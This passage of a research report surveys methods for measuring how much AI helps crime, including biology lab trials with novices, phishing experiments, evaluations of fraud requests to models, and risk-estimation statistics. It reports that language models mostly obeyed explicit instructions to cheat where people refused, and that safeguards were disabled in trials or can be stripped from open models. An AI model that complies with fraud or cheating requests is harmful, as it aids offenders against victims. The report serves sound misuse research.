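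Evidence from the booter market suggests that even a small obstacle can have a temporary effect. About half of the booters that the FBI seized in December 2022 returned, typically within a day and often under almost the same name, but Vu and colleagues found that the new addresses attracted 80 to 90% fewer visits than the old ones. Total attacks still recovered within six weeks. If AI users behave similarly, the effect of a block would be largest in the first days, and an average over six months would show very little of it. Legal chatbots are also much easier to find than illegal websites, so users would probably switch within hours rather than weeks.

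Downloadable models weaken these designs further because people who run them on their own computers keep access through outages, national blocks and new safeguards. The release date of such a model is known, but people everywhere get access at once, which leaves no unexposed country for comparison. Offenders also need time to adapt the model, so any rise in crime would be gradual rather than a clear jump at release. As these models improve, blocking a commercial chatbot removes less of what offenders can do. Losing a phone app may still stop a teenager from making nude pictures, but it would not affect a fraud gang that runs a model on its own server.

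## Running randomised trials on safe substitutes

In a randomised trial, researchers assign access to AI at random, whereas in a natural experiment somebody else decides who loses it. But researchers running a trial have to replace the crime with something harmless. Some give volunteers a proxy task, such as producing a safe virus in a laboratory. Others send fake scams to people who have agreed to be in a study, or let participants cheat the researchers out of a dollar or two.

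People often call these trials "uplift studies". *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends dropping the phrase, because an uplift study need not be a randomised trial. Researchers should instead name the AI system, the outcome, the population and what the comparison group could use, because changing any of these can change the result.

### Cheating for small stakes

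Criminologists often study the decision to offend by giving people hypothetical scenarios. A respondent might read about a driver who has had four beers and faces a long walk home, then rate how likely they would be to drive in the driver's place. Researchers randomly vary the details, such as the chance of meeting a police patrol, to see which ones change the answers.

Researchers could do the same for AI. Half the respondents might read about an angry ex-boyfriend with a "nudify" app on his phone, and the other half about one who would have to edit the photograph by hand. Both groups would say what they would do in his place. The difference between the groups' answers would be a rough guide to the app's effect on attempts, which tests of skill don't measure. But stating an intention has no consequences, and people may not know what they would do, or may not admit it.

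In games played for money, cheating is a real dishonest act. Alain Cohn, Michel André Maréchal and Thomas Noll (2015) had 182 inmates of a maximum-security prison toss coins in private, and paid them for each winning toss they reported. Honest players would report wins about half the time, so a group that reports 60% wins has misreported roughly a fifth of its losing tosses. Cheating in the game was correlated with breaking prison rules. Zhixin Dai, Fabio Galeotti and Marie Claire Villeval (2018) similarly found that fare dodgers on public transport cheated more at dice than passengers with tickets.

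Cheating in these games is therefore related to breaking rules elsewhere, but that isn't enough to predict how AI changes crime. Doubling the prize might make people cheat more in a coin game without making any of them more likely to rob a bank, and giving them a chatbot could have the same effect.

Nils Köbis and colleagues (2025) used a dice game to study what people do when a machine can cheat for them. Participants earned more for reporting higher rolls. When they reported the rolls themselves, about 95% were honest. That fell to fewer than one in five when a machine reported for them and they told it only how to weigh accuracy against profit, which let them profit from a lie without stating it.

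In other experiments, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, either to a person or to a language model. They did not consistently ask for more cheating from the models than from people. But people often refused when explicitly told to cheat, while the models mostly obeyed. AI could plausibly increase the number of attempted frauds, because a fraudster who needs an accomplice could use an obedient chatbot instead of having to find a willing person. The dice game cannot establish the size of that increase, because its participants had no victim to face and no prison sentence to fear.

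### Novices in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial on a proxy task, held in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the leading chatbots as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked.

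The participants spent four hours a day for eight weeks on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless and could not reproduce by itself. Their only laboratory training was in safety. They had to work out which method to use and how to run the machines, and pick the materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Staff who did not know which group a sample came from judged whether it met the standard.

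The success rates for single tasks in this table come from Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids accurately | 78% | 82% |
| Growing human cells | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% |
| Producing the virus | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| Cells, DNA and virus (the core workflow) | 6.6% | 5.2% |

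Only nine people finished the core workflow, four with AI and five without. The success rate was 1.4 percentage points lower with AI, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from about −9 to +6 points. The trial was too small to tell whether AI increased successes by as many as six per hundred novices or reduced them by as many as nine. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they observed, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

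After the trial, the researchers decided to combine all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further before failing, with higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 tracked steps, and they succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. The chatbots of mid-2025 probably helped novices a little with lab work, but are unlikely to have tripled their chances of success.

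A pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory had suggested a larger effect, but with only ten people. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues asked staff without laboratory experience to insert a gene into bacteria and get the bacteria to make proinsulin, from which the body makes insulin. Three of the five people with ChatGPT o1 succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large in favour of AI about one time in four. The results after a second attempt are unclear, because the paper reports three successes in the control group but describes only two. Experts also helped anyone who got stuck, which may have hidden part of the AI's effect.

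Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that such studies should describe how AI helps people rather than aim for statistical significance. Description proved useful in their own study, where they observed an earlier version of ChatGPT that could see and talk repeatedly telling volunteers to press a red button on machines that had none. But a government deciding whether to restrict a model also needs to know how large the effect is, and ten participants are too few to establish that.

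### Why novices gained more on screen

Novices gained far more from AI when they could do the whole task on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology questions and coding problems from eight test sets. Their accuracy was about 5% with the internet alone and over 17% with AI.

The trial's figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, although it is widely quoted as showing that AI made novices "4.16 times more accurate". Multiplying odds of 5 to 95 by 4.16 gives about 18 to 82, so accuracy rose from 5% to about 18%, or to about three and a half times its original level. The results for most of the test sets come from just ten people without a scientific background, who switched between working with and without AI in a fixed rather than random order. Another 47 people, who had scientific training and could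 program, typically did one coding task each.

Novices with AI beat experts without it on three of the four test sets that allowed a comparison. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had what Zhang and colleagues call "ample time".

Part of the gap between on-screen and laboratory results arises because people at a screen can copy the chatbot's answer, while people in a laboratory still have to keep the cells alive. In the on-screen trial, chatbots working alone often outscored novices who were using them, so the trial largely measured how good the chatbots were and how willing people were to trust them. Both groups in the Active Site trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot, perhaps because a video shows what healthy cells look like and how to handle them.

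Another possible reason is that much of AI's advantage on the other test sets came from finding the right information. The one test set on which AI did not help was a long virology problem for which Zhang and colleagues gave every novice the key scientific paper. Novices with AI scored slightly lower than those without it (0.53, compared with 0.58). This evidence is weak, though, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help.

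Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went through the Active Site novices' chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks and found that the chatbots had often given bad advice. Many people had assumed that the novices failed for lack of manual skill. To assemble the DNA, participants first had to choose the right pieces from a set of 17, which is a problem a computer can solve. Of the 77 people with AI, 60 got as far as requesting materials. The original analysis counted 56 of those 60 as having chosen correctly, but many had requested wrong pieces along with the right ones. According to the notebooks, 27 of the 60 used the wrong pieces in their last attempt, and another four used the wrong method. Of the 29 who got both right, 12 (41%) succeeded.

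If the chatbots had advised all 60 correctly and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 of the 77 (32%) would have finished the task, compared with 18% of the group without AI. This estimate is probably too high, because people who chose the right pieces may also have been better at the bench work. Even so, better advice alone might have produced a substantial effect. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes.

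### Attack plans on paper

Other trials stop at the planning stage, where researchers can ask about an attack itself because nobody carries it out. In the largest recent one, reported in July 2026 in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, researchers at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights had 527 non-experts write plans for a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack. Participants used either a search engine or an unnamed, unreleased AI model. Specialists then graded the plans without knowing which ones involved AI.

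One group wrote plans with AI from the start. Another wrote plans without it and improved them with AI the next day. The researchers counted uplift as "material" only if AI raised the same score in both comparisons by at least a tenth of the scale, and both increases were statistically significant after a strict correction for testing many scores. Only the radiological plans met this standard. In the chemical scenario, AI improved the non-scientific side of plans that people had already drafted, but this did not qualify as material uplift.

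Such a strict rule prevents false alarms but can easily miss a real effect. Vaccaro and colleagues argue for the opposite approach, because overlooking a dangerous model is worse than investigating a safe one. They want trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter, and lenient corrections for multiple tests. They reviewed nine earlier evaluations of AI on harmful tasks. Four did not report an uplift ratio, the other five reported ratios between 0.94 and 2.5, and only one of the nine had released its data.

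The grades are also opinions about plans that nobody tested. A specialist may rank two plans correctly but misjudge each one's chance of success by a factor of a hundred, for example by rating a plan as 20% likely to succeed when the true figure is 0.2%.

### Fake scams on willing targets

Fraud is easier to imitate, because researchers can send a fake scam to a real person. Fred Heiding and colleagues (2024) sent phishing emails to 101 volunteers. For some volunteers, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet searched the web for information about the recipient and used it to write the email.

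| Type of email | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Generic phishing email | 12% |
| Written for the person by a human expert | 54% |
| Written for the person by AI alone | 54% |
| Written by AI and checked by a person | 56% |

AI emails got four and a half times as many clicks as generic emails, but did no better or worse than emails written by a human expert. The right comparison depends on what a gang did before it used AI. A gang that sent everybody the same message could gain a great deal, while one that already researched its targets would mainly save time, which a click rate doesn't measure. With about 25 people in each group, the true click rates for AI and the experts could differ by more than 25 percentage points. But the advantage over generic emails is too large to be luck, and it fits the trial of 7,700 people in which tailored AI emails got nearly three times as many clicks.

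*A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026) cites later work by Heiding and Simon Lermen in which phishing emails from AI models deceived 11% of older volunteers. That figure alone shows that older people are at risk from such emails, but it doesn't show that the risk is greater than from emails written by people.

Researchers generally ask for consent in vague terms and explain the deception afterwards, because telling volunteers exactly what is coming would ruin the experiment. Even so, people who know they are in a study may be more suspicious than usual, or may click because they expect every email to be safe. This affects both groups, so it matters less when comparing two kinds of email than when estimating how many people would click in ordinary life.

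Even after a click, money is lost only if the target enters a password and the bank lets the payment through. An ethics board that accepts a fake parcel notice is unlikely to accept a fake two-month romance, so this kind of trial can't cover the romance scams that take someone's life savings.

### Fraud tests without a fraudster

Mai, Gausen and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tested how much AI helps with longer frauds without involving real victims or offenders. They wrote scripts of twelve requests for help with a romance scam, the impersonation of a chief executive or an identity theft, from planning to avoiding detection. They tried many variations of these scripts on 14 models, for a total of 20,088 evaluations. Another AI model graded each response from 1 to 6, after the researchers had compared its grades with human experts' grades.

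In 88.5% of cases, the model refused or produced nothing that a criminal could use directly. In 67.5%, it refused or gave no more than the experts thought a basic web search would provide. Two models altered to remove their safeguards produced ready-to-use material more often, in 22.5% of their responses. The researchers conclude that the information current models provide adds relatively little to fraud unless the user makes an extensive effort to get round the safeguards.

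These averages depend on which requests the researchers chose. Half of the prompts openly stated the criminal purpose, which a sensible fraudster would avoid, and innocent-sounding versions of the same requests got more help. A fraudster also needs only one good answer. Across all models, 5.6% of responses contained ready-to-use material. If each request independently had that chance of producing some, a person who made twelve requests would have about an even chance of getting it at least once.

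More fundamentally, the evaluations do not measure uplift the way a randomised trial would. Nobody attempted a fraud with or without the model, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not measure what a web search would have found. Even an accurate comparison with web search would miss AI's help with volume and translation, which probably matters more to a scam compound than information does.

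### When a substitute can stand for the real outcome

Clicks, finished laboratory steps and graded plans are *surrogate outcomes*, measurable results that researchers use in place of the outcome they care about. Medical researchers do the same when they measure blood pressure instead of waiting ten years for heart attacks.

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed that a surrogate can replace the real outcome if it predicts that outcome and if, once we know someone's surrogate result, also knowing their treatment doesn't improve the prediction. The treatment must have its whole effect on the outcome through the surrogate.

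Suppose the surrogate is completing one laboratory step, and the real outcome is completing an entire project. The figures are invented.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Complete the step | 10% | 20% |
| Of those, complete the project | 30% | 15% |
| Complete the project overall | 3% | 3% |

A trial of the step alone would show AI doubling success, even though AI makes no difference to how many people finish the project. Prentice's criterion fails here because people who completed the step with AI are only half as likely to finish as people who completed it without AI. Perhaps the chatbot helped them complete a step they did not understand, and they could not cope when the next one went wrong.

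Safe substitutes can also make AI look less useful than it is. If a project has ten steps and AI raises the chance of completing each from 50% to 60%, a trial of one step would find that AI multiplies the chance of success by 1.2. But if success at one step doesn't depend on the others, the chance of completing all ten rises from about 1 in 1,000 to 6 in 1,000, a factor of 6.2. Hong and colleagues separated their workflow into individual tasks and supplied the laboratory and materials, so their trial can't show how AI's effects on each task would combine in a real project.

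A treatment can improve a plausible surrogate and still make the real outcome worse, as happened with the heart drugs encainide and flecainide. After a heart attack, patients with many irregular heartbeats are more likely to die, and the drugs suppress those beats, so doctors reasonably expected them to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this on patients whose irregular beats the drugs had already been shown to suppress. Of the 755 patients who took one of the drugs, 63 died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo. The drugs had suppressed the irregular beats but harmed the heart in another way.

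Doctors discovered this by counting deaths, but researchers can't run a trial that counts bioterrorist attacks, so they can't check Prentice's criterion for the outcome that worries them most. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest checking proxies on similar tasks that are safe to measure. If uplift on one of these tasks reliably predicts uplift on the others, it may also predict uplift on a dangerous task that resembles them.

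One proposed plan describes each task with 18 numbers, which represent properties such as its complexity, the biology or programming it requires, the tools it needs and how easily others could detect it. A formula uses these numbers to calculate how similar two tasks are. Researchers would then measure uplift on many pairs of tasks to find out how similar two tasks must be before results on one predict results on the other.

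The proposal is sensible, but nobody has yet carried it out, and the constants in its example are assumed for illustration. The example gives a protein-making exercise and a plan for acquiring biological materials a similarity of 0.78, from which it calculates an 88% chance that one is a valid proxy for the other. With the same constants, two tasks with a similarity of zero would still have a 68% chance.

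The standard for a valid proxy is also low. The detailed protocol sets it at a correlation of 0.25 between uplift on the two tasks, at which uplift on one task explains about 6% of the variation in uplift on the other. (In the main text, the threshold is 25% of the variation.) Researchers would need about 120 pairs of tasks for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation that weak, which is feasible for short computer exercises but not for laboratory tasks that take eight weeks.

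Even if the check succeeded, researchers would still have to extrapolate from harmless neighbouring tasks to a real attack. An attacker has to obtain materials without arousing suspicion and work in secret for months, which none of those tasks requires. Phishing requires much less extrapolation. A bank that runs phishing drills could test whether clicks are a good surrogate for losses by comparing the kinds of email that get clicks with the kinds that cost its customers money.

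### Students, criminals and experts

About four fifths of the participants in the Active Site trial were undergraduates, and the researchers paid them by the hour. Someone determined to kill people might work harder than they did, and a professional fraudster knows things that students don't.

This objection is weakest for manual skills, since a would-be terrorist who has never held a pipette is probably about as unskilled with one as a student who hasn't. It is stronger when offenders start from a different skill level, because researchers then have to decide how to apply the students' results to them. Suppose AI raises students' success rate at a task from 5% to 7%. For a gang that already succeeds half the time, the same proportional increase would raise the rate to 70%, but the same increase in percentage points would raise it only to 52%. The trial on students can't show whether either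 estimate is right.

Researchers could test the objection by recruiting people more like the offenders. Cohn, Maréchal and Noll, for example, have studied prisoners. Former scam workers could chat with actors posing as targets, using AI in half of the conversations, and no one would lose any money. These participants would know the work, although they would all have got out or been caught.

In biology, the argument is about whether trials should study novices at all. Many people who have attempted biological attacks had scientific training. Members of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, had university degrees in science, and the FBI concluded that a US Army biodefence researcher had sent the anthrax letters of 2001. Trained people can ask a chatbot precise questions and notice when it is wrong, so they may benefit from a new model long before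 novices do. A regulator who waits for novices to succeed in a trial might then act too late.

Weak evidence suggests that experts gain more from AI. OpenAI (2024) had 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students work on questions about creating biological threats, and gave half of each group a version of GPT-4 that would answer dangerous questions. AI raised the accuracy of answers by 0.88 points out of ten for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, but neither increase was statistically significant. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than complete novices. Hong and colleagues found no sign that earlier experience changed AI's effect on the task of growing cells, but all their participants had so little experience that the study could hardly have detected a difference.

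People who favour testing novices point to how many there are. Suppose one person in a million wants to carry out a biological attack, in a country with 100 million novices and 100,000 biologists. On average, 100 novices and 0.1 biologists would want to attack. If AI raises the novices' chance of success by one percentage point, it adds one successful attack on average. If it raises the biologists' chance by 30 points, it adds 0.03. The argument depends on AI helping novices with the whole attack, and for a real pathogen the gain could be far smaller than one point. If it were a hundredth of a point, the novices would add only 0.01 attacks, compared with 0.03 from the biologists.

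Trials therefore need both novices and experts. Experts are harder to recruit and differ much more from one another than novices do, but researchers can compare each expert with themselves by having them do two tasks of similar difficulty, one with AI and one without, in random order. This removes differences between experts from the comparison, though someone who learns a trick from the chatbot in the first task may use it in the second.

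Safeguards also affect the results. The Active Site novices used models with the safety filters switched off, so the trial estimates how much AI could help someone who had already got past the filters. In the computer-based trial, almost 90% of the participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty with the safeguards, but they were answering test questions, not asking for help with an attack. A trial could separate the effect of the model from the effect of its safeguards by giving one group no AI, one an ordinary model, and one the same model without safeguards. The difference between the first two groups would be the uplift from the product as sold, and the difference between the last two would be the uplift that the safeguards prevent.

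After Amazon's trial found uplift on radiological plans, the company trained the model further and improved its filters. In a follow-up test, the model no longer exceeded the limits. That result applies to a model that Amazon controls, but anyone who downloads an open model can remove its safeguards, as the altered models in the fraud evaluations show.

### Models that are out of date when the results appear

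In an essay for the research nonprofit METR, one of the organisers of the Active Site trial writes that four frontier models came out during the trial. The trial took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million. The results appeared six months after the last session, and by late 2026 every model in the trial was well behind the best available.

| What participants or evaluators did | AI tested | Results published |
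|---|---|---|
| Made proinsulin in bacteria | ChatGPT o1 | December 2025 |
| Worked towards a harmless virus | Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5, o3 and others; GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 near the end | February 2026 |
| Answered biology questions on a computer | o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4 and others | February 2026 |
| Planned attacks on paper | An unnamed model before release | July 2026 |
| Sent fraud requests to models | 14 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, o4-mini and Grok 4 | 2026 |

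An old trial is still useful because it shows how well people do without AI, which changes more slowly than the models do. Before the Active Site trial, specialists disagreed about how many novices could finish such work unaided, and most expected more than the 6.6% who did. Researchers planning future trials can start from that figure and use it to choose a large enough sample.

The METR essay proposes running large trials about twice a year, each covering several models, and using cheaper tests in between. It accepts that this schedule is too slow for a model that anyone can download, because the developer can't withdraw it if a later trial finds a problem.

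Researchers can also update part of an old trial by giving its recorded questions to a new model. If the new model chooses the right DNA pieces where the old one chose wrongly, a repeat of the trial would probably find more uplift. But participants would have asked different follow-up questions after a better first answer, and researchers can't tell from a transcript whether they would have carried out the advice correctly.

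Vaccaro and colleagues propose forecasting uplift from benchmark scores, which cost far less to obtain than trials. Researchers would use the trials done so far to fit a regression of measured uplift on benchmark scores, then use it to predict a new model's uplift. In the Anthropic results they list, uplift on a virus-reconstruction exercise rose from 1.32 with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 1.82 with Opus 4 and 1.97 with Opus 4.5, so newer models helped more. But three points from one exercise are far too few to fit such a regression, and benchmark scores predicted laboratory results poorly in 2025. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a test of troubleshooting in their own specialties, but the Active Site novices failed to assemble their DNA when o3 was one of the models they were using.

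## Turning partial measurements into an estimate of harm

Each method so far supplies at most a few terms of the harm equation. To estimate harm uplift, researchers have to combine figures from different studies and fill the gaps with judgement.

### A worked estimate for fraud

Suppose that without AI, fraudsters would send a million messages a year, 0.1% of them would succeed, and each success would cost the victim $5,000. The fraudsters would then take $5 million a year from 1,000 victims.

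Now suppose AI writes 51% of the messages, the share that Hao and colleagues estimated for spam. These messages succeed a fifth more often than the others, and AI also raises the number of messages by a tenth. If *s* is AI's share of messages, *r* is how often AI messages succeed relative to the others, and *v* is the number of messages relative to a world without AI, then

**growth in losses = *v* × [1 + *s*(*r* − 1)] − 1 = 1.1 × [1 + 0.51 × 0.2] − 1 = 21%**

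Losses rise to about $6.06 million. If AI changes neither success nor volume, *r* and *v* are both 1 and losses don't grow, no matter how many messages AI writes.

The next table replaces each point value with a range. The last column shows how growth in losses changes when one input varies across its range and the others stay fixed.

| Input | Evidence that could supply it | Point value | Range | Growth in losses |
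|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's share of messages | Detectors run on real messages | 51% | 14% to 70% | 13% to 25% |
| Success of AI messages relative to others | Randomised trials of fake scams | 1.2 | 1 to 3 | 10% to 122% |
| Number of messages relative to no AI | Natural experiments, interviews with former scam workers | 1.1 | 1 to 1.5 | 10% to 65% |
| Loss per victim relative to no AI | Victim surveys and bank records over several years | 1 | 0.8 to 1.2 | −3% to 45% |

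The ranges are invented, although the 14% is the estimate for business email compromise and the 3 is based on the largest phishing trial. The success ratio causes most of the uncertainty. AI's share, which researchers have measured best, causes the least, so a better detector would barely improve the estimate. A better detector would help more if AI messages turned out to be three times as successful, because an increase in the share from 14% to 70% would then raise growth from 41% to 164%.

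The number of messages is the hardest input to find evidence for. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) found no public source with complete data on the number of AI-enabled attacks on large financial firms, let alone an estimate of how many attacks there would have been without AI.

Researchers use *Monte Carlo simulation* to vary all the inputs together. A computer draws a random value for each input, calculates the losses, and repeats this thousands of times. With the ranges above, most results would fall between no change and about two and a half times the original losses. The 21% estimate is near the bottom of that span because the input ranges extend much further above the point values than below them. Multiplying four best guesses therefore may not give the best guess of the total.

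The simulation also has to account for any relationship between the inputs. Fraudsters who use AI to send far more messages may put less care into each one, so a high volume would tend to go with a low success rate. If the simulation draws the two independently, it will produce too many results in which both are high.

### Defenders and displacement

The 21% estimate holds only if nobody reacts to the fraud. Suppose banks start delaying unusual payments, which stops 15% of all frauds, including those that don't involve AI. Losses then come to $5.15 million, only 3% more than without AI. But if the delays cost banks and their customers $500,000 a year, AI has added about $650,000 in losses and precautions. The $500,000 belongs in the estimate only if banks would not have introduced the delays without AI.

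Defenders also use AI. The National Academies' *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks* predicts that AI will favour attackers in the near term, though investment could later shift the advantage to defenders. The Bank for International Settlements bulletin *A Mythos moment?* (2026) similarly finds that AI strengthens both sides but that the costs may favour attackers. Both suggest the direction of the effect, but neither gives a number to put in the equation.

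Criminologists use the term *displacement* for offenders switching to another crime, place or target when their opportunities change. Suppose some of the people behind the extra $1.06 million of fraud used to steal card numbers, and losses from card theft fall by $400,000 when they stop. Harm uplift is then $660,000. Fraudsters can also displace each other, since a victim who has lost everything to one fraudster has no money left for another to take.

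Most research on displacement is about measures that make crime harder. Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers (2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of such measures and found displacement in 26% of their observations. In another 27%, crime also fell in places or among targets that the measure did not cover. Evidently, offenders who are blocked in one place don't always commit the same amount of crime elsewhere. But most of those studies were about physical places, and a fraudster can probably change scams more easily than a burglar can change neighbourhoods. Researchers estimating AI's effect on one kind of fraud should therefore also track the crimes that its perpetrators are most likely to have given up for it.

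### How large would an error have to be?

Researchers often suspect an error they can't measure. They can use *quantitative bias analysis* to work out how large that error would have to be to overturn their result.

For example, smokers had about nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers, but sceptics suggested that some hidden trait caused both the habit and the disease. In 1959 Jerome Cornfield and colleagues showed that such a trait would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers to explain the whole difference, and nobody could name one that came close.

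Suppose data on real crimes show that fraudsters who use AI succeed 1.2 times as often as those who don't. Perhaps the AI users are simply more skilled. If skilled fraudsters succeed twice as often as unskilled ones, and 30% of the fraudsters without AI are skilled, skill would explain the whole gap if 56% of the AI users were skilled:

**(1 + 0.56) / (1 + 0.30) = 1.2**

A difference between 30% and 56% is quite plausible, so a ratio of 1.2 would be weak evidence that AI helps. A ratio of 3 would be much stronger evidence, because even if every AI user were skilled, skill would account for a ratio of only 2 / 1.3, or about 1.5.

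When researchers have no idea how common the hidden trait is, they can use the *E-value*, which Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding proposed in 2017. For a ratio *R* above 1, it is

***E* = *R* + √(*R*(*R* − 1))**

The E-value for a ratio of 1.2 is about 1.7. To explain the result away, an unmeasured trait would have to be linked to both AI use and success by ratios of about 1.7 each, or more strongly to one if its link to the other is weaker. For a ratio of 3, the E-value is about 5.4.

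The method also works on the whole fraud estimate. Defences and displacement would have to remove 17.5% of losses to cancel the 21% increase. An error in the detector could not cancel the increase, because the assumed rise in volume would still add 10% even if AI wrote none of the flagged messages. Someone who doubts the estimate would therefore do better to examine the evidence on volume and success before the detector.

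### Harms too rare to count

These calculations need at least some cases, but a researcher who studies AI-assisted biological attacks may have none. If an event never happens in *n* independent trials, its true probability could still be as high as about 3/*n*, the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval. This is the *rule of three*. It comes from finding the probability at which *n* trials without an event would occur only 5% of the time:

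**(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n***

For events over time, the upper limit on the yearly rate is 3 divided by the number of years without an event. If four years pass without an AI-assisted biological attack, the true rate could still be 0.75 attacks a year. The lack of attacks so far is weak evidence that the risk is low.

A single event is weak evidence of how often such events occur. *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* describes a Swiss project whose participants pointed to only one large-scale misuse of research, the anthrax letters of 2001. With one observed event, the 95% confidence interval for the expected number runs from about 0.03 to 5.6, so the upper bound is more than 200 times the lower.

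Waiting for more data takes too long. Suppose attacks occur once a decade and AI doubles the rate. In 90 years we would expect 9 attacks at the old rate and 18 at the new one. If researchers declare an increase when they see at least 15, they will be wrong about 4% of the time when nothing has changed, and will detect a real doubling about 79% of the time. They therefore need roughly 90 years of data for the usual 80% chance of detecting a doubling, even if they already know the old rate exactly. If they have to estimate the old rate too, they need nearly 180 years of data from before AI and another 180 from after.

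A tenfold increase would be detectable in about three years, but by then there would probably have been several attacks.

Researchers can get more data from *precursors*, such as failed plots, arrests and attempts to buy dangerous materials. If there is one attack a decade and 20 failed plots for every attack, there are two failed plots a year, and researchers could detect a doubling of that rate in about four and a half years.

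Estimating attacks from the number of plots works only if the ratio of plots to attacks stays the same, and AI could change it. If AI helps plotters succeed without attracting new ones, attacks could double while the number of plots stays flat. Police may also find more plots because suspects leave chat histories, which would look like an increase in plotting. Recording how far each plot got and why it failed would therefore help. If plotters used to fail at making a weapon and now make one but fail to use it, an obstacle has probably disappeared, even if the number of plots has not changed.

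### Multiplying the steps of an attack

Another substitute for counting attacks is to break one into steps, estimate the chance of passing each, and multiply. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, divide a biological attack into six: planning, acquiring an agent, enhancing it, preparing it for use, delivering it and evading detection. If an attacker has a 30% chance at each step, the chance of completing all six is

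**0.3⁶ = 0.07%**

Suppose a task has six steps, each with a 30% chance of success. If AI raises the chance at the first step to 90%, the overall chance of success triples. It also roughly triples if AI raises the chance at every step to 36%.

Each step's probability must be conditional on success at the earlier steps. Suppose an attack has six steps, and half of all groups are competent and pass each step 50% of the time, while the other half pass each step 5% of the time. About 0.8% of all groups would complete the attack. That is about 18 times the 0.04% found by multiplying the average pass rate of 27.5% across all six steps, because the groups that pass the early steps are nearly all competent.

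Attackers can also complete some steps in more than one way. If an attacker can try three independent ways of getting an agent, each with a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. A model that includes only one of them underestimates the attacker's chance of success.

Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson (2020) used a chain like this to ask who is most likely to cause a biological catastrophe. They assumed that weak actors greatly outnumber powerful ones but are less likely to pass each step. With many steps, the culprit was probably a powerful actor, because almost all the weak ones failed at some step. With fewer steps, weak actors quickly became the more likely source. If that is right, an AI system that lets people skip steps could change who carries out attacks as well as how many there are. Sandberg and Nelson also found that when steps differ in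 difficulty, the hardest one largely determines who succeeds, so help with an easy step adds little.

Anterola and colleagues did not calculate a total for biological attacks because they judged that there was too little evidence. Most existing tests measure the information AI can provide about planning and parts of enhancement, and there are no agreed AI tests for preparation or delivery.

### Asking experts how likely an epidemic is

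Where data are missing, researchers ask experts for estimates. In a *Delphi study*, the experts give their estimates separately, see one another's numbers and reasons, and then revise. This reduces the influence of whoever speaks first or loudest, but it can't supply information that none of the experts has.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) was the largest study of this question up to then. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments, to estimate the chance that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. They estimated it first without conditions and then assuming each of 13 possible advances in AI.

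| Situation | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| No conditions | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with protections against misuse of AI and compulsory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The difference between 0.3% and 1.5% may reflect more than the effect of AI's virology skills. Someone who imagines AI matching the virologists by 2026 probably also imagines faster progress in other kinds of AI, weaker control over it, or both. To isolate the effect of one skill, the institute would have had to ask about two worlds that differed only in that skill.

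Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 did so by April 2025, so the condition had already been met. If the conditional forecasts were a good guide to what people would believe, later estimates should have risen towards 1.5%. In a survey that began after August 2025, the median was still 0.3% (Parry, Williams and colleagues, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The comparison is imperfect because the later survey had different participants and a slightly broader question, which also covered outbreaks causing $1 trillion of damage. But it suggests that people's answers about a hypothetical advance may not match how they react when it happens.

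The 77 participants behind that median also disagreed widely. A quarter put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter at 1% or more, at least a 200-fold difference.

### How well have these forecasters done?

Before the results of the Active Site trial came out, Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to predict them. The forecasters overestimated how much AI would help novices in a laboratory, but they expected it to pass the virology test later than it did.

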